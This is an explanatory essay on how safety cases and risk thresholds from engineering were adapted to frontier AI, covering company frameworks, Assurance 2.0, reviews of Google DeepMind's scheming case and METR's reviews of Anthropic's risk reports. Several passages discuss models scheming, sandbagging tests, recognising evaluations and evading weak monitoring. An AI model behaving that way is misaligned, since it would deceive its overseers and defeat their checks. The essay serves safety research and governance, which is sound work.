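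The institute's alignment team writes safety cases to find out what researchers still need to discover, whereas an oil company writes one for the original purpose of getting permission to operate. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) explained that breaking a broad safety claim into smaller problems lets different researchers work on them in parallel. A sketch can be valuable for this purpose even if its conclusion turns out to be false.

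In a 2025 paper also called *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the institute listed open questions. Some are about method: how to word the top claim, which notation to use, how to measure confidence in an argument, and how far an argument for one system applies to others. Others are scientific, such as whether testers are seeing a model's full ability, whether future models could sandbag, and how far current training methods encourage models to deceive.

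The open questions are basic ones that a nuclear engineer could already answer in their own field, such as how to word the top claim and roughly what evidence a regulator will expect. In the post about the paper, the institute's researchers said that nobody could yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?*, an informal survey of people working on them, found no consensus on whether safety cases would make frontier AI much safer.

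### What the AI versions changed

The AI versions cover a narrower range of harms. British offshore safety cases also concentrate on major accidents, but the operator must identify all of them. The cyber template assesses only one kind of harm, so somebody else would have to write safety cases for the others and argue that the combined risk is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues limited their paper to catastrophic risks mainly because companies' safety frameworks did so. The narrower scope makes the work manageable but leaves out most of the harms people already experience from AI, such as discrimination and bad advice.

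The adaptation also changed when safety cases are made. Clymer and colleagues, Buhl and colleagues, and Goemans and colleagues focused mainly on the decision to deploy a model. They say that safety cases could also cover training, and Buhl and colleagues describe one that grows with the system from the design stage onwards, but the detailed examples start with a finished model. One practical reason is that developers do not know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. A model can still be dangerous before its release, which was the argument for licensing development as well as deployment. Feakins and colleagues, who include a safety engineer, consider the neglect of earlier decisions a serious departure from the original method.

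The evidence also differs, because the depot operator shows that the protections work, while a developer making an inability argument shows that its model is not capable enough to cause serious harm. This is a strong argument while it holds, since it doesn't depend on safeguards. But developers are trying to make their models more capable each year. In May 2025, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because its tests could no longer clearly rule out that the model would give serious help with biological or chemical weapons. From then on, the company had to argue that its safeguards worked.

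### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised

Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both included safety cases in their safety frameworks by 2024, though their policies have since moved in opposite directions. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, listed a "safety case with red team validation" as one level of protection for dangerous models. Anthropic's early plans for its more capable future models referred to "affirmative cases", which means much the same.

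Google DeepMind extended the requirement. Its framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could create a risk of severe harm, for instance by giving substantial help with cyberattacks. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it would write a safety case for any model that reached one of these levels, and would make the model generally available only if a corporate governance body approved the case. The September 2025 version also applied this commitment to large-scale internal use of models at certain levels, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. This partly addresses the danger that models can pose before release.

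The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps the safety case as a supplement to the company's assessment of the risk that remains after its safeguards. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the review must also come before high-risk internal use. The company can update a safety case after release but must send important changes back for review. A new, lower tier of "tracked" capabilities requires a risk assessment but no safety case.

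The reviewers may also consider whether another company's public model is equally dangerous and less well protected, in which case releasing Google's adds little risk. An operator could not defend an unsafe oil platform by pointing to a worse one nearby. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged this version an improvement overall, but noted that it still relies on the company's internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. British offshore operators, by contrast, have to satisfy a regulator.

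Anthropic weakened its commitment. On 10 February 2026, it still described its policy as requiring an affirmative case once a model could do a certain amount of AI research. The case had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explain how the company had reduced them. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from July 2026, says that developers of dangerous models should make a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. But this is now a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone because a careful company that paused would fall behind less careful ones. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the February rewrite, says that the rewrite broke promises on which many people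 had based important decisions.

Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports cover much of what a safety case would, including the dangers, test results, safeguards and the company's reasoning, and Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. A safety case must show that the system is safe enough, but in a Risk Report Anthropic can conclude that the risk is high and the benefits justify it, or that competitors' models would create much of the danger anyway. The chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and an independent trust must also approve the report if the comparison with competitors plays a major part in the decision.

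The policy retains a firmer commitment for cases where Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay development until it has the strong argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

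## Safety engineers examine the adapted safety cases, 2025 to 2026

Safety engineers had argued about safety cases for years before AI developers adopted them. From 2025, some of these engineers examined the AI versions closely, and many of their objections were the same ones they had raised about aircraft safety cases.

### The Nimrod crash and Leveson's critique

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The defence company BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod over the previous few years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 report. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork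 and left many hazards unresolved. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the crash.

Haddon-Cave wanted better safety cases, but Nancy Leveson, whose system-safety methods Dobbe had applied to AI, doubted the use of safety cases at all. In a 2011 paper, "The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation", she argued that they invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She thought engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis. She also found little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents.

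Supporters of safety cases accept some of these criticisms. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the method can become a bureaucratic exercise if the people using it don't change how they think about safety.

### How Assurance 2.0 deals with doubts

Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International developed Assurance 2.0, a stricter way to write and review safety cases. The writers of a safety case first build a positive case, using strong evidence and logically valid steps to support the main claim. They and outside challengers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and try to resolve them. Finally, they record any remaining doubts and decide whether the risk is acceptable. They aim to reach a point where no credible doubt could change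 the decision.

Defeaters come in three kinds. The petrol depot's operator claims that the automatic switch fails at most once in 200 attempts, and offers 600 successful tests as evidence.

| Kind of defeater | What it challenges | Example at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The switch failed three times last month |
| Undermining | The evidence | The technician copied half the results from an old logbook |
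| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | All 600 tests took place in summer, and the switch sticks in frost |

Assurance 2.0 also examines how much each piece of evidence contributes. One measure compares a reviewer's confidence in a claim (C) before and after seeing the evidence (E):

weight of evidence = P(C given E) − P(C)

Suppose a reviewer is already 90% sure that the switch is good enough, because hundreds of other depots use the same model, and the test record raises that confidence to 92%. The final figure is high, but the record added only two points. More summer tests would add even less. A successful winter test would add more, because a switch that sticks in frost would probably fail it.

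Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the method to the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. They concentrated on new kinds of cyberattack and wrote out a hypothetical argument:

1. The developer can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days.
2. No new kind of attack in the past did more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection.
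3. A new kind of attack made with the model would therefore stay below $1 billion too.

Writing down the steps makes it easy for a reviewer to find the weak ones. The first step holds only if staff go from each task to the next without delay, and Barrett and colleagues include a defeater that people would not follow the emergency plan under pressure. The third step assumes that attacks made with AI will be no faster or more destructive than earlier ones. Barrett and colleagues do not present this as a strong argument, and they point out that it counts only financial damage.

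They also tried to calculate how much confidence a whole argument deserves. In a fragment with seven parts, all of which had to be true, they found that 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each part. One method multiplies the seven probabilities, which gives about 95.2%. A more cautious method adds up the doubts, and seven doubts of 0.7% total 4.9%, which leaves 95.1%. The two methods diverge in longer arguments. With 100 parts at 99.3% each, multiplying gives about 50% confidence, while adding up the doubts gives 30%.

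Barrett and colleagues thought it would be very hard to reach 99.3% for claims about uncertain future events. A developer could do better by supporting one claim with several different arguments, since all of them would have to fail to leave the claim unsupported. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, Barrett and colleagues had language models play the experts in a Delphi exercise. Reproducible estimates can still be wrong, though, and copies of the same model may all overlook the same thing.

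Many safety engineers distrust such figures. In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners were negative about methods that put numbers on confidence, and only one was positive. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say the totals mean little in absolute terms and are useful mainly for comparing versions of an argument.

### The BIG argument from York

The cyber template is about what a model can do. Habli and colleagues, at the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, think that a safety case also has to cover the setting in which people use the model. They call their proposal the BIG argument, for balanced, integrated and grounded. It combines three levels of argument:

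1. **Ethics.** People share the benefits and remaining risks fairly. For example, no group bears the risks without getting any of the benefits.
2. **The whole system.** The AI, the equipment around it and the people who operate it are together safe enough, including when conditions go beyond those the designers intended.
3. **The model.** A model built for one purpose meets the requirements that follow from the second level. For a general-purpose model, the argument covers its dangerous capabilities and the guardrails on them.

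One example is a satellite that uses AI to detect wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, which the engineers turn into testable requirements. The service must detect 95% of the active fires the satellite captures, locate each one to within 200 metres, and alert the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting. Another hazard is that a false alarm sends crews to the wrong place, so false alarms must not exceed the existing service's average of 52 a month. The engineers then work out what the model must achieve for the whole service to meet these targets.

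A safety argument about a model alone would leave out many ordinary dangers. In the clinic from the STPA example, the developer might show that its language model cannot help anyone build a weapon, but a patient with chest pain could still die because the model's alert went to a nurse who had gone home.

Habli and colleagues even argue that a general-purpose model cannot produce harm on its own. To make a biological weapon with a model's help, for instance, somebody must want to make one and have the resources to do it. This point is reasonable for misuse but less helpful for an AI agent that can run commands and send messages, because the developer has already given it much of what it would need to do damage.

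The BIG argument shows where a frontier developer's safety case would fit, but gives little detail about what it would contain. For general-purpose models, Habli and colleagues rely on capability tests, independent audits and red teaming, and refer readers to the preliminary templates that AI researchers had already written.

### Objections from Feakins, Habli and Morgan

Habli returned to the subject in 2026 with Shaun Feakins, a doctoral researcher at York, and Phillip Morgan of York Law School. Their paper is much more critical of the AI versions. Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues had both introduced safety cases by mentioning the dangerous industries that use them. Feakins and colleagues reply that this is a reason to use safety cases for AI only if AI developers also adopt those industries' methods. Otherwise, they think developers should use another term for presenting evidence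 when they deploy a model.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases concentrate on deployment. A jet engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and firing birds into it is only one of many checks. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to justify their early decisions in the same way, such as whether to remove information about weapons from the training data, or whether to build a model whose reasoning people cannot read. They also oppose the separate safety case that Hilton and colleagues suggest for the first phase of training, because decisions in one phase affect the others. They think a healthy organisation matters more as models become more capable, whereas Hilton and colleagues imply that arguments about a developer's culture are relevant only for weaker systems.

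The comparison with engines is somewhat unfair, because an engineer can calculate how a thicker blade will behave before anyone makes it, while AI developers can't calculate the effect of a change in training data and have to depend more on testing. The safety case should still include the training decisions, since a reviewer could learn what the developer considered and why.

Feakins and colleagues also found places where the argument was missing. In the cyber template, the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of attack has evidence beneath it but no reasoning to connect the two. A successful drill may show that staff can take a model offline, but the safety case also needs an argument that they could do so quickly enough to prevent serious damage. The seven-day argument that Barrett and colleagues had sketched was an attempt to supply one.

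The hazard analysis was also thin. Under the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a wrong goal that a developer accidentally trains into a model is a hazard if it could cause any harm, but Clymer and colleagues count only catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues ask when a wrong goal would become a hazard under this approach, and who would decide. A model that flatters its users, for example, could cause psychological harm long before it could cause a catastrophe.

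Feakins and colleagues' own worked example, on biological and other weapons, also leaves a lot out. In it, the developer cannot remove every dangerous fact from the training data, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests, then adds another kind of safety training for requests that still get through. A named person then accepts the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues do not say how much each measure reduces the risk, or how high a risk that person may accept.

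They note that the severity of extinction risks appears to be infinite, and suggest using the British principle that a firm must make risks as low as reasonably practicable. Under this principle, a firm adds safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. This works for an oil platform, but if the harm is infinite, even a tiny reduction in its probability would justify any expense, so the developer could never stop adding safeguards.

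### Safety integrity levels

Feakins and colleagues compare AI developers' capability levels to safety integrity levels, which engineers use to specify how dependable a protective device must be. The generic standard IEC 61508 has four levels. For a device that acts only occasionally, they are:

| Level | How often the device may fail when it has to act |
|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 times |
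| 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

The engineers begin with a risk assessment. At the depot, the risk of a fatal fire was 100 times too high, so the operator needed a device that failed no more than once in 100 times. The chosen switch fails once in 200, which is within level 2. Each higher level also requires stricter design and checking. The car industry uses its own version, based on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the danger and whether the driver can control it.

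Google DeepMind's critical capability levels describe how dangerous a model could be without safeguards. A comparable description of a petrol depot would be that its tank holds enough fuel to kill the neighbours. This kind of description helps show that protection is necessary but does not specify how often the protection may fail.

Feakins and colleagues call the two systems only a potential analogue, and think industry-wide standards for the AI levels could be valuable. They mention that engineers have long had reservations about safety integrity levels. For software, nobody can run enough tests to demonstrate a very low failure rate, so the standard relies on developers following approved methods. One reservation is that it is hard to show these methods deliver the promised rate. AI developers would have the same difficulty, and would have no approved methods to follow.

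### A review of Google DeepMind's scheming case

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that it could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The argument had two premises:

- To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and what surrounds it.
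- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the premises using Assurance 2.0 in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Stephen Barrett had led the study of the cyber template, and Bloomfield had co-designed the method. The six reviewers had experience in safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning or model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. Each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents.

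The group followed Leveson's advice and set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy. Its members first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid influencing each other. They then checked its logic step by step, worked out how the model could cause harm, and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the safety case.

#### What the case was about

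The first problem was that the safety case did not define "severe harm". Google DeepMind had written in another paper that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers answered that a developer must still state what its own safety case covers. They adopted a definition: a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

The reviewers also could not tell exactly what the system was. It might be the language model alone, or the model with tools, long-term memory and software for carrying out plans. The paper applied the safety case to "internal deployment" without specifying whether this meant Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. A model that helps a few researchers can affect far less than one that helps write code for billions of phones. The reviewers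 needed a description of the system, such as an STPA control structure diagram, to see what it could affect and who could stop it.

The safety case was meant to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months. During that time, Google DeepMind would be working to make its models better at planning and at understanding their surroundings, abilities that are useful in a product but also make a model better at scheming. The reviewers wanted the safety case to include the observations that would lead the company to stop relying on the argument.

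#### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The first premise depended on a claim by Phuong and colleagues that normal oversight had stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging a company. They inferred that a model under similar oversight would need comparable stealth. The reviewers found no case studies or data behind the claim about humans and looked for counter-examples.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. One estimate put the cost at over $2 billion in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, nobody involved was hiding anything, but somebody with access to an important system made a change that the ordinary checks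 failed to stop.

CrowdStrike's loss shows that severe harm is possible in this way, but Knight Capital's does not, because it is below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion. Google DeepMind could object that both were accidents, whereas its safety case was about deliberate sabotage. But if an honest mistake can get through the checks, sabotage that looks like one probably can too. Making sabotage look honest would take some stealth, though not necessarily as much as the most skilled humans have.

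#### What the tests showed

Google DeepMind supported the second premise with tests of stealth and situational awareness. The reviewers considered whether the results were more likely if Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities than if it had them. They judged the evidence moderate for the claim that the model did badly on these tests, and weak for the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. One reason was that Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model fails a test on purpose.

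The reviewers did not publish probabilities because they thought the figures would be too subjective. The two members who weighed the evidence found the exercise a good way to think about it but could not use the results directly.

Their first counter-case developed this criticism of the tests. The second was about the limits of human oversight, since AI systems work faster than employees, produce more than people can check, and may all make the same mistake at once. The third was that no set of product tests is sufficient on its own. An airline regulator also examines how a company trains its staff and investigates its mistakes, but this safety case covered only the model.

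The counter-cases closely resemble the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues had recommended. Feakins and colleagues object to that idea because risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. Their correction of the history is fair, but the ministry's decision is not a reason against having somebody argue the other side. Doing so also directly addresses Leveson's complaint about confirmation bias.

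#### How far the criticism goes

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues praised Google DeepMind for publishing its safety case and tests, and thought the safety case was clearer than most public explanations of why a frontier model is safe. They attributed its shortcomings to the state of the field. In the safety case, Phuong and colleagues had themselves listed several defeaters (reasons the argument might fail), but did not estimate how serious they were or explain why the company could accept them.

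The reviewers judged the document by the standard for a deployment decision, but they could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or had published it as research. The company may have had a system model and a fuller hazard analysis that it did not publish. So the review is strong evidence that the public argument was incomplete, but it does little to show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

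It also showed that such a review is feasible. The work took about four person-months, much of it spent reconstructing information that Google DeepMind could have supplied. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have sent the safety case back early and asked for that information.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

The evaluation organisation METR has had much more contact with the developer whose work it reviews. Anthropic sent METR several drafts of its first report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR asked for more evidence and received some of it in writing and some in conversation. Both the report and the review changed several times as a result (METR, 2025).

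*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses a later document. Anthropic does not call this section of its *Risk Report* (2026) a safety case, but the structure is similar. The company makes eight main claims, the first being that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then lists reasons it could be wrong, including that the models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

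Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the company's training or safeguards. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples in the confidential version of the report made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

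Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues checked whether an argument met the standards of safety engineering but did not estimate the risk. METR's reviewers, who come from AI research, did estimate the risk, so they could accept a conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it. A manager deciding whether to release a model needs both kinds of review, because a low risk today is less reassuring if the company's methods would not detect a higher risk next year.

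METR's October review was fairly brief and relied only on the confidential report. Anthropic could have removed passages or blocked publication but did neither, and METR says it made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, also drew on extensive confidential data. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose that it had done so. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

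The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case could publish without permission, but they saw none of the confidential evidence. They recommend showing such evidence to trusted outsiders under controlled conditions and giving them more access as the stakes rise.

### Greenblatt's case for risk reports

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research agrees with Leveson that people who have to argue for safety will think less clearly about danger. He adds another objection, that an AI company would very likely go ahead even if it could not write a good safety case, so its staff would be under pressure to produce a bad one. A British nuclear operator, by contrast, needs the regulator's approval to go ahead.

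Greenblatt wants companies to publish risk reports instead. Each would collect the important evidence for and against danger, including security incidents, cases of models misbehaving, broken commitments and interviews with employees. It would not have to conclude that the model was safe, or even state a level of risk. Independent reviewers would check the report and say whether the company had removed anything important from the public version. Anthropic's Risk Reports and METR's reviews of them resemble this arrangement, although Anthropic does state how high it thinks the risk is.

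Greenblatt discusses a serious objection. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. If evidence is scarce, a failed safety case suggests the developer should stop, while a risk report that finds no compelling evidence of danger suggests it may continue. The developer also decides where to look for evidence. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should be on the developer, but doubts that a poor safety case would persuade anyone to take strong action. He would include a safety case in the risk report so that others could criticise it.

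Feakins and colleagues respond that Greenblatt is describing safety cases done badly. Engineers have long criticised "paper safety", and a proper safety case should combine evidence about risk from throughout development. This addresses his complaint about one-sided evidence but not his complaint about incentives, because better methods would not make a company stop if nobody could force it to.

### What the AI researchers had conceded and what may not transfer

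The AI researchers had already admitted many of the gaps that the engineers found. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was still "little clarity on what frontier AI safety cases would look like", and Hilton and colleagues published a long list of open questions. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that both groups discussed the earlier stages of development, but only briefly.

Anthropic's experience supports the engineers' emphasis on real systems. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman said his team had written a couple of detailed safety cases for imaginary future models. The team's priorities changed dramatically when it had to work with a current model and the security measures Anthropic actually had.

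Better reviews would not solve the underlying scientific problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are planning to verify and audit safety claims before there is much to check. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and developers do not make standardised claims that an auditor could check. By contrast, an engineer reviewing the depot's switch can look up its failure rate and the accepted way to test it.

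The critics also doubt that all of their own methods will work for AI. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to work poorly because models are unpredictable. They particularly doubt formal methods, in which engineers prove mathematically that software meets its specification. Engineers already find these hard to use on ordinary programs, and a general-purpose neural network is far more complex.

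They are more hopeful about simpler tools, such as a hazard log, which lists each known hazard and who has to deal with it. Developers already publish much of what would go into one. Turning a hazard into a precise requirement is harder. The engineers who designed the wildfire satellite could take their limit on false alarms from an existing service, and engineers in established industries can often start from official standards. Frontier developers have no comparable standards, so Feakins and colleagues consider setting precise requirements one of the biggest challenges for advanced AI.

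## Risk-management standards meet company frameworks and law, 2024 to 2026

The most basic requirement is a limit on how much risk to accept. Aviation and nuclear regulators have long set numerical limits. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish thresholds above which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. Under that commitment, they could define the thresholds by what a model can do instead of how likely it is to hurt people, and most of the companies that published a framework defined them that way.

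### How regulators decide what risk is acceptable

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reviewed the risk limits used in other industries. In American aviation, a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. The British nuclear regulator considers a plant unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below 1 in a million.

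Between two such limits, many industries require risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a test that Feakins and colleagues suggested for AI. Under this test, a firm may leave out a safeguard only if it would cost grossly more than it is worth. Koessler and colleagues trace the approach to a British law of 1974 on health and safety at work, but the Court of Appeal had already applied the cost test in 1949, in a case about a miner who died when an unsupported tunnel collapsed.

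The petrol depot from the first section shows how the test works (the new figures are also invented). With its automatic switch, the depot should have an average of one fire every 200,000 years. Suppose that a fire would kill all ten neighbours and that the operator values preventing a death at £2 million. Each neighbour's yearly risk of death is then 1 in 200,000, which is between the two nuclear limits. The expected loss is £20 million ÷ 200,000, or £100 a year, and £3,000 over 30 years.

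A second switch would remove nearly all of this risk and cost £6,000 over the same period. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but under ALARP the operator would probably have to fit it, because a cost of twice the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. A foam system for £500,000 would cost about 170 times the benefit, so the operator could leave it out. The law does not set the multiple at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. Critics call the test vague and say it encourages excessive caution and holds back innovation, but it also makes a firm look for cheap improvements even after it has met the upper limit.

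The numerical limits look more scientific than they are. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable frequency ranges from once in a million years to once in 100 billion years, depending on the industry and country. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from somebody else. Shipping regulators, by contrast, calculated airlines' revenue per death, treating revenue as the measure of aviation's benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. This would be hard to repeat for AI, since much of the value of a scientific discovery made with AI may never appear in the developer's revenue.

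How strict a risk limit is also depends on which accidents it covers. American rocket launches used to have separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast, each about 30 in a million. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which is about the sum of the old limits. If an AI developer set separate limits of 1% a year for ten kinds of catastrophe, it could meet all of them and still run a total risk of nearly 10% a year.

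### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is easier to apply than a limit on risk, because the developer can test the model and compare the result with the threshold. But two developers with equally capable models can create very different risks if one lets only its own staff use the model and the other sells access to the public. Koessler and colleagues found that when companies set capability thresholds, they mostly considered whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe and paid little attention to how likely that was. A threshold set this way can even be too strict, for instance if the people who would misuse the model have no access to it.

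"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" (2024) recommends that companies use both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push risk above that level without extra safeguards, and then make its everyday decisions by testing for those capabilities. The paper argues that regulators should eventually set the acceptable level, since the risk falls mainly on the public.

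The main advantage of risk thresholds is consistency. A company can express the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, such as expected deaths, and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. If it sets a capability threshold for each separately, one may allow far more danger than the other without anyone noticing. Setting a risk limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide, once an expensive model is ready, that whatever risk it poses must be acceptable.

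But nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which understand the models, and governments, which have intelligence about possible attackers. A limit on risk also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of a scenario. One might estimate how much the model helps an attacker obtain a pathogen, and another how much it helps the attacker release it. An assessor who sees only one step would find it harder to influence the overall estimate.

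Because of these problems, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions for now but not determine them. A company could keep a capability threshold that its own risk estimates suggest is too loose, if it had good reason to distrust those estimates. This is sensible when the estimates are unreliable, but it means the risk threshold will do little to restrain a company that wants to go ahead.

### An event tree for a reactor

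Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of a rare accident from the failure rates of a plant's parts. They draw an event tree, which starts with one fault and branches according to whether each safeguard works or fails. In a hypothetical reactor, a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. Either of two emergency pumps can cool the reactor alone, and each fails to start one time in 100. If both fail, the fuel melts, and the concrete building around it leaks in one of every ten meltdowns.

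| After the pipe breaks | Chance per year | About once in |
|---|---|---|
| The first pump starts | 0.001 × 0.99 | 1,000 years |
| The first pump fails and the second starts | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 100,000 years |
| Both pumps fail and the building holds | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 11 million years |
| Both pumps fail and the building leaks | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 100 million years |

Engineers combine event trees with fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its causes. A fault tree for the pumps might show that half of each pump's failures come from a generator that supplies both. The pumps would then fail together about once in 200 times instead of once in 10,000, and the building would leak once in 2 million years, 50 times as often as estimated from the event tree. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded most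 of the backup generators.

Engineers can use the calculation to decide where to spend money, even if the final figure is wrong. Here, a second generator would do far more good than a third pump on the same supply.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) turned this method into a procedure for general-purpose models. They had to change it because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as engineers do with a power plant. An AI system, unlike a pump, might also find a way around its safeguards that no one had thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the problem to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

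Assessors start from a list of the model's features instead of its parts. The list covers what the model can do, what it knows about dangerous subjects, what it has access to (the internet, for instance) and which areas of life it could affect. For each feature, they imagine it at the highest level plausible for that model, hold the others fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from the model's skills, such as hacking, as well as harm from its mistakes. They then write out the steps from the feature to the harm and estimate how likely each step is.

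For a misuse scenario, the calculation can be as simple as this:

chance of harm = chance that the model has the ability × chance that somebody misuses it, if it does × chance that serious harm follows, if somebody does

In an invented example, assessors put the chance that a new model can carry out a major cyberattack at 20%. If it can, they think there is a 10% chance that criminals will get past its safeguards within a year, and if they do, a 5% chance that the attack will cause $500 million of damage. The chance of all three is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. Test results can support individual estimates. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, the assessors could use that as partial evidence for the 10% estimate, after considering how closely the tests resembled a real attack.

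Assessors record each probability as a broad band, usually covering a factor of ten or more, on a scale from more than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion. They rate severity on a six-level scale that goes up to a global catastrophe, and a table converts each combination of probability and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. If assessors disagree, they revise their estimates using a version of the Delphi technique, and the team uses the highest remaining estimate. The final report card gives the worst scenario for each group of features, because an average could hide it.

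### The objection that the inputs are guesses

The pump's failure rate comes from a record of similar events, but the three percentages in the hacking example are guesses, and multiplying them can produce a figure that looks like a measurement. If each percentage could be three times too high or too low, the true risk could be anywhere from 1 in 37 to 1 in 27,000. A company that accepts a risk of 1 in 100 should stop if the risk is 1 in 37 and go ahead if it is 1 in 27,000.

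Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are subjective, that nobody can check them against events that have never happened, and that a different team might not reproduce them. They reply that a developer who releases a model has to judge the risk anyway. If the assessors write down each step with its evidence and assumptions, other people can find and dispute weak steps. For a global catastrophe, even a rough estimate can be enough to act on, because a small chance of an enormous loss is still a large expected loss.

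The reply gives a good reason to write the estimates down, but it does not show that they are accurate enough to compare with a limit. Choosing the highest estimate makes the result more cautious but no more accurate. The procedure partly answers Dobbe's complaint that a single number leaves out the dangerous situations behind it, because every estimate comes with a written scenario. But the procedure was largely untried, and the published version of the tool was still an early spreadsheet in its first round of user tests.

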